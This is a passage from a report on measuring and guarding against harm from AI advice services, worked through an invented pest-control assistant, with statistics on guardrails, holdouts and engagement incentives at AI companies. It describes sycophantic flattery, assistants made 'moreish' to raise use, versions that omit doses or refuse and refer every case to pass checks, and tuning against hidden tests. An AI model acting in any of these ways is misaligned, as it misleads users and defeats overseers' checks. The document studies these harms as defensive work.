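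Sycophancy in individual replies has therefore probably decreased, but there is no good evidence yet that fewer people are harmed by an adviser they like. Companies also still have a commercial incentive to seek users' approval. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

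## Monitoring outcomes and deciding when to stop a change

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between favourable A/B results and the doubts of some of its testers, and it later said it had chosen wrongly. The choice is easier for a team that has decided before the test which results would stop the release. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the outcome and the smallest harm to it that would stop a release.
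2. Keep a holdout group, meaning users who stay on an earlier version for a long time.
3. Follow up a random sample of users on each version, including those who have left.
4. Have experts grade a sample of the advice without knowing which version gave it.
5. Set guardrail measures, which a change must not worsen however much it improves the main one.
6. Break the results down by group.
7. Name someone who can block or reverse the change.

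### The smallest harm that would stop a release

For the invented pest service, the outcome could be the share of farmers whose pest problem is gone four weeks after they first asked about it. The four weeks should run from the first question, because counting from the last visit would allow more recovery time for farmers who keep coming back.

The team then picks the smallest fall in the share of infestations resolved that would stop the release, regardless of how many more farmers came back. For this service, a fall of two percentage points would mean 400 more unresolved infestations.

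A team that phones 50 farmers will hardly ever find statistically significant harm, so releasing every change that shows none rewards weak tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a stricter rule from the music service Spotify. For each guardrail, the experimenters choose a margin in advance and run a non-inferiority test, in which the starting assumption is that the change has done that much harm. To reject that assumption, the confidence interval has to exclude a fall as large as the margin.

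Suppose 3,000 farmers on each version answer a follow-up call, and 60 per cent of those on the old version and 59 per cent of those on the new one say the problem has gone. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 3.5 points and a rise of 1.5. The fall is not statistically significant. A team willing to accept a fall of up to five points could release the new version, but a team with a limit of two points could not, because a three-point fall is still quite possible.

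Spotify also tests each of these measures for a clear fall, including the ones it hopes to raise. A version can pass a test that allows a fall of up to five points and still show a clear fall of three. Someone then has to decide whether the gain elsewhere is worth it.

### How many farmers have to answer

The number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

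p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pest problems resolved with the old and new versions. A two-sided test at 5 per cent, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the versions are equally good, sets z₁ at 1.96. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and 80 per cent power sets z₂ at 0.84. The first bracket squared is about 7.85.

fall from 60 to 58 per cent: n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2436) / 0.02² ≈ 9,500

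fall from 60 to 55 per cent: n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

With 10,000 farmers on each version, the team could reliably detect the two-point fall only if 95 per cent of them answered. If 3,000 on each version answered, a fall would have to be about 3.6 points for the team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The team would miss a two-point fall about two times in three.

These figures are optimistic if the service assigns whole villages to a version, because neighbours share weather, pests and shops. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of farmers phoned per village and ρ measures how alike farmers in the same village are. With ten farmers per village and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,530 becomes about 2,220.

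Running a test for longer doesn't always help. A confidence interval normally narrows with the square root of the number of users, but Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that the intervals for several of Bing's key measures did not narrow as the experiment went on. A team that cannot phone enough farmers should acknowledge that its calls can detect only large harms, and look for smaller ones in the advice itself and in a holdout group.

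### Holdout groups and long tests

Several small declines in outcomes can each go undetected and add up to a large one. Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who see none of the changes under test. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes this as a way to measure the combined effect of many experiments over the longer term. *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years* (Kohavi) reports that Bing held out 10 per cent of its users and changed the group once a year.

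A holdout of ten per cent of the pest service would be 2,000 farmers. If 40 per cent of farmers in each group answer the phone, the team can compare 800 in the holdout with 7,200 on the current version, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about five points. The team would probably detect the combined drop from five releases that each lost one point, but could not tell from this comparison which releases caused it. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem with long tests of a changing product.

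Holdouts also disadvantage the people in them. A service cannot leave 2,000 farmers with a version it knows gives a wrong dose, so safety fixes have to go to everyone. The holdout then measures the effects of all changes except those fixes.

Long tests are valuable because people gradually change how they respond to a product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that people using Google's search pages became more or less willing to click on advertisements depending on the quality of the ones they had already seen. A short test that adds more advertisements can show extra revenue and end before people have learned to ignore them.

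The slow change is hard to measure because the immediate effect of extra advertisements is much larger and varies with the season. To isolate the slow change, Google ran two versions for about three months and then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from how the earlier months had changed the users.

The researchers also showed the new version to a different random set of users each day and compared them with people who had used it for weeks. This let them watch habits change during the test instead of waiting until the end. As a result of this work, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

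The pest service could use the same design to test whether an assistant makes farmers more dependent. After two groups of farmers had used different versions for three months, both would get the same version, and staff would ask them to identify five common pests from photographs. If the farmers who had used the friendlier version did worse, it had probably weakened their skills. Only versions that have passed the shorter checks should go into such a test.

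Sigerson and colleagues give two cases in which a short test would have rejected a change that later raised use. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had overtaken the holdout group's after three months. When Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher a year later. An adviser that treats engagement as a guardrail could block such improvements.

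Changes in content ranking on social media take around a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily use. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, as effects measured at Google roughly did, only about 15 per cent of it will have appeared after a week and 88 per cent after three months. A surrogate index, which predicts long-run effects from short-term measures, can partly make up for short tests, but a team needs at least a few long tests to check its predictions.

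### People who do not answer

The follow-up sample has to come from everyone assigned to a version on the first day. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests can contain too many highly active users and miss anyone who was inactive while the test ran. In an advisory system, the people missed could include farmers who got one bad answer and gave up.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports the earlier study at Penda Health in Kenya, which gave the AI Consult tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Staff called patients eight days after their visit, and about 38.5 per cent responded in each group. At that rate, the pest service would have to phone about 4,000 farmers on each version to get 1,530 answers.

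More calls would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias that arises when farmers with bad results are less likely to pick up. Suppose the true share of problems resolved is 60 per cent on the old version and 55 per cent on the new one. On the old version, 40 per cent of farmers answer whatever happened to their crops. On the new version, farmers whose problem has gone still answer 40 per cent of the time, but those who still have pests are annoyed and answer only 30 per cent of the time. The survey result for the new version is then:

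(0.55 × 0.40) / (0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.30) ≈ 62 per cent

A fall of five points now looks like a rise of two. One clue is that the overall response rate has dropped from 40 to 35.5 per cent. Similar response rates across groups, as at Penda, are reassuring, but the groups could still differ in what kinds of people respond.

To correct the bias, the team can pick 200 non-responders at random from each version and try much harder to reach them, by calling in the evening or sending someone to the farm. In this example, about 51 per cent of the non-responders on the new version have solved their problem. Weighting responders and non-responders by their share of users gives 0.355 × 62 + 0.645 × 51, or about 55 per cent, which is the true figure. With only 200 people, the corrected figure has a margin of error of several points, but it would show that the people who answered were unusual.

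People with health problems can be especially hard to follow up. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, invited 149 people back a year after an experiment on social and emotional uses of AI, and 114 completed the new survey. Of those 114, 47 per cent had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 74 per cent of the 35 who did not complete the survey. The response rate was very good, but the survey still under-represented the people an adviser on personal problems would most need to hear from.

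### Grading advice without knowing the version

Experts can judge advice long before its results are known. In the early Penda study, 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits from the patients' notes, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool or that anyone was studying one. They knew what resources a Kenyan clinic had, which matters because advice that is ideal in a city hospital can be useless where the recommended test or drug is unavailable.

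The better notes at Penda may have influenced the graders even without the label. The pest service would have a similar problem, because an agronomist would recognise its friendlier style from the first line. Staff could cut each answer down to the diagnosis, treatment, dose and warnings before grading it, and a second group of graders could judge whether the full reply is clear.

A service that wants outsiders to trust its grades should also have someone else choose the graders. The study came out of a research partnership between OpenAI and Penda, and OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians and helped with the analysis.

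By the same formula, the pest service would need about 1,140 graded answers per version to detect a rise in wrong doses from 2 to 4 per cent. Agronomists could grade that many in a few weeks, without a phone survey. This makes grading the best early check on harm from inaccurate advice, although it cannot detect harm from advice that is correct but too expensive to follow.

### Setting guardrails

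*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) defines guardrail measures at Microsoft as those that do not clearly show whether a feature succeeded, but that the team does not want to harm significantly. Its example is page load time. Most new features slow a page slightly, which is acceptable, but a large delay generally is not. The textbook by Kohavi and colleagues distinguishes guardrails that protect the organisation from those that detect problems with the experiment itself.

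An adviser also needs guardrails that protect its users. The limits below are examples for the pest service, and the last column shows how a worse assistant could still stay within each limit.

| Guardrail | How to measure it | Example limit | How a worse version could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Blind grading by agronomists | Wrong doses rise by less than 2 points | It leaves the dose out |
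| Repeated questions | Same pest, same crop, within three weeks | Share of farmers rises by less than 2 points | Farmers give up |
| Flattery | 200 test questions proposing a wrong dose | It agrees with no more than 10 | It disagrees with everyone |
| Referral to an agronomist | 100 test cases that need one | It refers at least 95 | It refers every case |

Each guardrail therefore needs to be paired with a second check. Graders should count a missing dose as an error, phone calls should include farmers who stopped asking, and the test sets should contain correct doses and routine cases. For a medical or personal adviser, referral would mean sending someone to a doctor, a crisis line or a lawyer when they need one.

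A team can revise a change after a breach instead of abandoning it. Bing (2013) tested extra links in its advertisements, which raised revenue but worsened measures of users' experience, probably because the links took up too much of the page. The team made room by reducing the average number of advertisements. The revised feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with no overall effect on users.

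Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good version to pass. If each of four guardrails has an 80 per cent chance of passing a harmless change, and the results are independent, the change has only a 41 per cent chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). Schultzberg and colleagues show that a rule requiring every guardrail to pass needs more power but no stricter significance level, because extra tests do not make a harmful version more likely to pass. With four guardrails, raising the power of each test from 80 to 95 per cent keeps the total risk of wrongly rejecting a harmless version at or below 20 per cent, but takes about 66 per cent more data. A small service is therefore better off measuring four guardrails well than using fifteen without enough data for them.

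### Breaking results down by group

An average can hide opposite effects in different groups, as it did for the Kenyan business owners whose results with an AI assistant depended on how well they were already doing. Before the test, the pest service should list the groups it will compare, by language, crop, region, whether farmers can afford treatment, and whether they are new to the service. An adviser on personal matters should also include people who were already in distress as a group.

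Harm to a small group is difficult to detect statistically. If 400 farmers speak a minority language and 200 use each version, an outcome would have to fall by about 14 percentage points for the team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even if every farmer answered. Staff should phone all of these farmers and read their conversations, because in a group this small a few clear complaints about advice in the wrong language are better evidence than a statistical test.

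Many comparisons also produce false alarms. Checking four guardrails in each of ten groups takes 40 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level about two will look significant by chance, one of them in the harmful direction. A single bad result in one group is a reason to collect more data from it. If the group's transcripts show the same fault, the team can act without waiting for a second test.

### Who can stop a change, and when

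The person who can stop a release should know the subject and have no stake in the usage figures. At the pest service this might be the head agronomist, whom a product manager could argue with but not overrule. This authority has to be in writing before the test, because usage results arrive within a week, and people who like them will have had a month to build support for the release by the time the phone survey is finished. OpenAI's revised launch rules allow faults in behaviour to block a release despite good A/B results, but somebody still has to be willing to use them.

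The evidence needed should depend on how bad the harm could be.

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed answer recommending a dangerous dose | Switch off answers on that product the same day and check similar ones |
| A guardrail outside its limit | Do not release; fix the fault and test again |
| An outcome estimate too uncertain to rule out the stopping limit | Keep the test small and collect more answers |
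| A clear fall in outcomes after release | Restore the previous version |

The last action is possible only if the team keeps the previous version ready to run, along with the documents and instructions it used. The team also needs a separate way to report serious incidents to the person in charge. During the early study at Penda, staff rapidly reviewed every case in which a patient had an adverse event and found none in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm.

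Checking results every day raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests at the 5 per cent level five times during an experiment, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. Using a level of about 1.6 per cent at each of the five checks brings that chance back to 5 per cent. For a dangerous harm, a team may reasonably accept more false alarms to stop sooner, but it should be as strict as usual about declaring success early.

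Early trends are especially misleading. A steady climb in the estimated effect often means nothing, because the first estimates come from few users and start far from the true value, then settle as more data arrives. Kohavi and colleagues show four days of a real experiment in which the estimate climbed steadily from well below zero. Anyone extending that trend would have expected the effect to turn positive by the sixth day.

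### When engagement rises and outcomes do not

The main warning sign is engagement rising while accuracy or outcomes stay flat or fall. With the pest service's friendlier style, for example, more farmers came back but fewer solved their pest problems.

Flat outcomes also deserve attention, because extra visits use up farmers' time and mobile data. Unusually large gains do too, which is why Meta's CharacterFlywheel team set a limit on win rates.

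The pattern can also have harmless explanations. If the advice might be dangerous, the team should restore the old version before investigating. Otherwise it can work through the following checks, most of which take less than a day.

| Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The groups were unequal from the start | Count the farmers assigned to each version |
| The measure now covers different events | Look at both halves of any ratio |
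| One version loses more records | Compare the logs with an independent count, such as the phone company's |
| A bug inflates the counts | Look for duplicate messages and automatic reloads |
| Farmers are trying out something new | Compare the first week with the fourth |
| Cheaper data or a pest outbreak brought people in | Compare only farmers assigned at the same time |
| The outcome is not yet due | Wait the full four weeks |
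| Too few farmers answered | Check whether the interval includes a worthwhile gain |

The team should check for a sample ratio mismatch, a split between groups that differs from the planned one by more than chance would plausibly explain, before looking at any other result. If the service meant to split 20,000 farmers equally but finds 10,200 on one version and 9,800 on the other, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 200 tests. Something has probably gone wrong with the assignment or the records, and the team can't rely on the comparison until it finds the problem. Microsoft's researchers also recommend continuously running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If far more than 5 per cent of these show a significant difference, the testing system is faulty.

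Dmitriev and colleagues describe how a metric can mislead when a change alters which events it counts. When Microsoft's MSN home page began opening links in a new browser tab, its average loading time rose by 8.32 per cent, although the page had not become slower. People no longer pressed the back button to return, so the average included fewer quick reloads. In another test, moving a block of links higher on the page cut its click rate by 40 per cent, because clicks rose by 74 per cent while views of the block rose by 200 per cent.

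Accuracy can fall even when more farmers get correct answers. Suppose 100 farmers each ask the pest assistant a question. The old version answers 75 of them and gets 90 per cent of those right, while the new version answers 95 and gets 82 per cent right. About 78 farmers now get a correct answer instead of 68, but about 17 get a wrong one instead of 8. The agronomist has to decide whether ten more correct answers are worth nine or ten more wrong ones, which depends on what the wrong ones recommend.

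If the pattern holds up under these checks, the team should treat it as real and stop the change. The team can restore the old style without knowing why the friendlier one lowered the share of problems resolved.

### What logs leave out

Some harms depend on why a person uses the assistant. Suh and colleagues studied problematic AI use, which they define as use that someone finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. In August 2024, their 114 participants reported how much they used AI for practical help, entertainment, companionship or escape from problems. A year later, the participants answered ten questions about problematic use.

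Stronger motivation of every kind predicted more problematic use. People who reported any wish for company or escape scored about half a point higher for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who reported none. Frequency of use accounted for about 18 per cent of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, while using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60 per cent. Suh and colleagues caution that these percentages are unstable in such a small sample.

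The result is preliminary for other reasons too. Participants reported their emotional and problematic use at the same time, so the study cannot show which came first. The two measures also overlap, because the scale behind the ten questions covers using AI to relieve anxiety. Only seven people scored above the midpoint for problematic use, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

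A team that tracks only hours and sessions can't distinguish someone who uses the assistant every evening to study accountancy from someone who uses it every evening to avoid their family. Software can estimate imperfectly from the text what people use the assistant for, but Suh and colleagues argue that logs may not show people's motives, so someone has to ask them. The team could ask a random sample of users a short question about why they use the assistant, once when they join and again every few months, and look for a shift towards emotional use.

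Even a full transcript is a poor guide to someone's mental state. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026) that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. They recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept and what they did.

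They also want tests to follow whole conversations. In one 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave desirable responses about suicide and self-harm less often as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Experts who grade only the last answer could miss such a decline.

### Linking donated transcripts to health records

Morrin and colleagues propose a monitoring system run by clinicians. Doctors would file short reports when they suspect a chatbot contributed to an episode of illness, and patients could choose to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records. The records would show hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm, none of which appears in a chatbot's logs.

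This would be much better evidence than news reports, but so far it is only a proposal. If only patients with suspected harm donate transcripts, researchers will learn what bad cases look like but not how common they are, so they also need transcripts from people who stayed well. The most seriously ill may be unable or unwilling to take part. Even a representative sample would show only which conversations come before illness, not whether they cause it, because people who are becoming ill may also talk to chatbots differently. Morrin and colleagues suggest that volunteers could later join supervised experiments comparing chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy, which would provide better evidence about causes.

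Donated data is unusually sensitive. Morrin and colleagues call on researchers to use as little of it as possible, anonymise it, store names separately and work in secure systems with strictly limited access. For example, a trusted third party can replace each name with a code. The chatbot company then sends transcripts and the health service sends outcomes under the same codes, so researchers can match them without receiving names, and the company receives no medical records.

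Codes are not enough, because the text can identify people. A transcript about a quarrel with "the only dentist in the village" identifies the dentist as well as the writer, and the dentist has not consented. Someone has to remove such details before researchers read the text. Consent is also harder when a person is in crisis, so researchers should ask again after the person recovers and make it easy to withdraw.

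The early study at Penda used only the 77.7 per cent of eligible visits whose patients had signed the clinics' general consent form, which covered research and follow-up calls. Patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study ended. The ethics committee did not require a separate form, because the care and the data collection were routine and the researchers saw no identifying details. The same arrangement would be hard to defend for intimate conversations with a general assistant, where people do not expect anyone to connect what they typed with their medical history.

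An advisory service should therefore ask separately for permission to phone users, to show their conversations to outside experts and to link them with other records. Someone who refuses should get the same advice as everyone else. Refusals leave another gap in the data, and the team should report its size alongside the results.

### When guardrails become targets

Goodhart's law applies to guardrails too. A team that rejects every version that fails the flattery test and keeps trying will eventually find one that passes, whether or not it flatters less in ordinary use. Morrin and colleagues similarly note that fixed sets of test questions lose their value as tests once developers train on them.

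Penda's early study shows how a monitoring measure can quickly become a target. AI Consult marks serious problems in red, and managers tracked the share of visits in which the final alert was still red. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better than those for whom the tool ran silently in the background. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked among their colleagues, and the share fell substantially. Clinicians could have achieved this by treating patients better, or by changing what they typed until the alert cleared. Managers could not tell which from the share alone. The physicians' blind grades were more convincing because nobody had ranked the clinicians on them.

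The best defence is to keep some measures out of both training and selection. The pest service could have an outside agronomist write 200 test cases that its developers never see. Only the person who can block a release would see the results, and they would tell the team whether the version passed but not which cases it failed. The service should also keep these cases out of its logs so that they cannot enter the next round of training.

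Keeping a test hidden from developers makes it much harder to tune an assistant to it, but the protection weakens with use. Suppose the hidden test catches a harmful version 80 per cent of the time. If the team submits ten equally harmful versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Using a hidden test to block releases therefore selects for versions that pass it, even if the developers never see the questions.

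Hidden tests also miss problems that the people who write them overlook. If the outside agronomist never considers whether farmers can afford a treatment, a version that recommends expensive sprays will pass every time. Phone calls to randomly chosen farmers are more reliable, because the easiest way to get more farmers to report that their pests are gone is usually to get rid of the pests. The service should give the calls more weight than any test set, replace the hidden cases every season, and limit how many versions the team can submit each season.

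## Who sets the target: users, companies and the law

The best argument for engagement as a target is that it respects users. People know more about their own lives than a developer does, and they tend to return to services that help them. A developer who decides users ought to want something else is being paternalistic and may be wrong. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening might be growing more isolated, or might have found the only listener available at that hour, and they probably know which better than the company does.

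Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, lists lecturing people and doubting their ability to make informed decisions among the ways an assistant can fail them.

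The argument relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people do shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute it with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest would like a refill, when the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

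### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a mathematical model in which each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The model assumes that the platform is run only to benefit its users, so the results don't depend on greed. They built the model for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chat if each reply is treated as an item in the feed.

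Each reply is worth v to the considered self for as long as that self still wants something. Reading a reply means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have done. After each reply, the considered self wants another with probability q. With probability p, the reply also makes the impulsive self go on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". An assistant could raise p by ending every answer with a tempting offer to continue.

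The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) replies on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) replies on average, which cost W each and are worth nothing. This gives:

average use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows five versions of an assistant, with v = 3 and W = 1.

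| Version | q | p | Replies read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Useful for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Moreish enough to maximise use | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions have the same average use, but the second gives people ten times the benefit. A team that measured only average session length could not tell them apart. If the team kept making the assistant more moreish, use would climb until people gained nothing from it, then collapse as they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks at zero benefit.

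Moreishness is not always harmful. If the more tempting replies are also more useful, benefit can rise with moreishness up to a point and then fall.

Usage can also mislead when people have no impulses to resist. Suppose an assistant gives advice worth 6 in a single reply, for a net benefit of 5. If it spreads the same advice over three replies worth 2 each, usage triples and the net benefit drops to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Version B of the invented pest service also spread its advice to farmers over more replies, by leaving out the dose.

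### When users' choices are a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose the impulsive self takes over after at most one reply in 20, every reply is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and people would read two replies from the best version. Their formula then caps the loss from maximising engagement at about 0.56, out of a possible benefit of around 4.

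A service may come close to meeting these conditions when it chooses between two screen layouts for the same vetted answers, but probably not when it chooses between different answers, because a correct dose is worth far more than a wrong one.

The model also assumes that people can accurately estimate how much they gain from a visit. A farmer who does not know that the recommended dose is wrong cannot make that estimate, and may return, even after calm reflection, to a service whose advice is damaging the crop. Users' choices are therefore a good guide only to things they can judge for themselves, such as whether a reply was clear.

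Asking people for their considered judgement helps with the first problem, impulse. Surveys produce far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out whether engagement is a safe guide. They describe several checks:

- See whether the changes that raise engagement also raise the ratings people give afterwards.
- Compare ratings for short and long sessions. If ratings rise with length and then fall, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.
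- Ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare it with the time they spent. In the example, users of the "more moreish" version wanted two replies and read five.

The last gap should not become a target, because people who never open the service have no regrets about using it.

An adviser should ask these questions after the user has seen some results. A month later, a farmer could give a considered and better-informed judgement of whether the advice was worth following. This still misses mistakes that people never discover, such as those of most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

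For some personal questions, the person's own considered judgement is almost the outcome itself. Whether someone was right to leave a secure job for a riskier one depends largely on what they value, so an expert panel could not settle it for them.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. The company says that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI can measure return visits from its logs, but the post gives no method for finding out whether people did what they came for.

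In a related commitment, OpenAI's Model Spec says that the company intends to optimise responses for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room to pursue time on site that benefits people, so someone has to decide which time counts as beneficial. The October 2025 version also says that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025).

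OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, and that the document covers the model rather than the whole product. A product team could therefore pursue engagement through other features, such as notifications, without changing how the model replies.

Anthropic's standard is closer to the considered self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they get real value and not out of compulsion. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve their skills.

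This is a better test than counting return visits, but it is harder to apply. Claude has to guess during the conversation what the person would endorse later, and Anthropic cannot check the guess without asking the person. Askell and colleagues openly describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that success as central to its mission. Elsewhere, Anthropic has warned that developers' business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit people's emotions for engagement or revenue.

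Meta's researchers are more direct about pursuing engagement. Nie and colleagues present CharacterFlywheel as a way to make social chatbots more engaging, and they report how far each version succeeded, so outsiders can check the results against that aim. Checking a promise to benefit users would require a published measure of benefit, which none of the OpenAI and Anthropic documents described here provides. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but these assess the models' replies, not how those replies affected users.

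### Subscriptions, advertising and growth targets

OpenAI argues that its commercial interests match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term. This is partly convincing. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however many messages they send, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so long sessions are not profitable in themselves. The company needs subscribers to renew, but people renew services they like, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to an assistant that took their side.

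Advertising strengthens a company's incentive to prolong use, because it can show more advertisements to people who spend longer in the product. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said that they would not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. The incentive alone is not evidence that OpenAI has done otherwise.

The evidence about growth targets is more direct. OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message telling staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal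 of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

OpenAI also wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company missed this target and several monthly sales targets in 2026. Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was close to a billion by late July.

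A target for user numbers can reward staff for flattering users, although it doesn't require them to. If the pest service told a manager to raise the number of returning farmers by 5 per cent, the manager would easily beat the target by using the friendlier style, which raises the number from 12,000 to 14,000, or about 17 per cent. However, 800 more infestations would go unresolved.

It is less certain whether OpenAI's targets have affected training in this way. The Decoder relays a report by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence in post-training, when developers tune a finished model for conversation. The Decoder presents ChatGPT's frequent follow-up suggestions as a visible result. Its account of these unpublished decisions is second-hand, and the suggestions are weak evidence because they can also be useful.

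### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the effort was to last eight weeks and that OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping features to make room for it. The article also describes strong competition from Google, whose Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Visits to ChatGPT fell in November, the second monthly decline of the year.

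OpenAI's executives have confirmed the code red and described it as a way to set priorities. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" (Nusca, 2025, *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish*).

Schechner and colleagues quote Altman as asking for "better use of user signals". They interpret this as a call to rely more on the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They also report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement.

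Their interpretation is plausible, but "user signals" could also include corrections and repeated questions, which would improve the answers if put to better use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman did not say exactly which fixes to prioritise. None of these reports shows that a later model gave more weight to thumbs ratings or return visits. GPT-5.2 came out within two weeks of the memo, but OpenAI had been working on it for months.

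The memo also suggests that companies can face pressure to seek engagement even when their AI adviser carries no advertisements. OpenAI delayed a source of revenue to make its product more popular, so in the short term it seems to have cared more about keeping its users than about earning money from them.

### Services that funders pay for

Charities and public bodies have less reason to prolong conversations, because each question costs them money and brings in none. But their users do not pay for the service, so these organisations depend on funders who may never meet a user. The number of people reached is the easiest result to report to those funders. FarmerChat's user count, for example, does not measure how many crops its advice saved.

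Suppose a funder pays the pest service $2 for every farmer who returns. Moving to the friendlier style would raise its income from $24,000 to $28,000. If the funder instead paid $2 for every pest problem resolved, the same change would cut its income from $24,000 to $22,400, because the share of the 20,000 farmers whose problems are resolved would fall from 60 to 56 per cent.

Paying an organisation for results can tempt it to distort them, for example by pressing farmers to report success, so someone independent should make the follow-up calls. A small charity may not be able to afford these calls, so a funder that wants results should pay for them as well as the software.

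This argument about incentives is not evidence that any particular charity tunes its assistant to please funders. Some funders also support better evidence, as The Agency Fund did with its four-level evaluation scheme.

### What the law requires

Several governments have acted against AI systems that manipulate people or encourage dependence. Most of the rules address companion chatbots or harmful design and only partly cover ordinary AI advisers.

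The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An AI debt adviser that pushed desperate people into ruinous loans could fall under either ban.

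Flattery that emerges from training on ratings is a harder case. A regulator would have to show that the flattery amounted to a manipulative technique, that it changed what people decided, and that significant harm was at least likely. If a company has never measured outcomes, the regulator will have less evidence.

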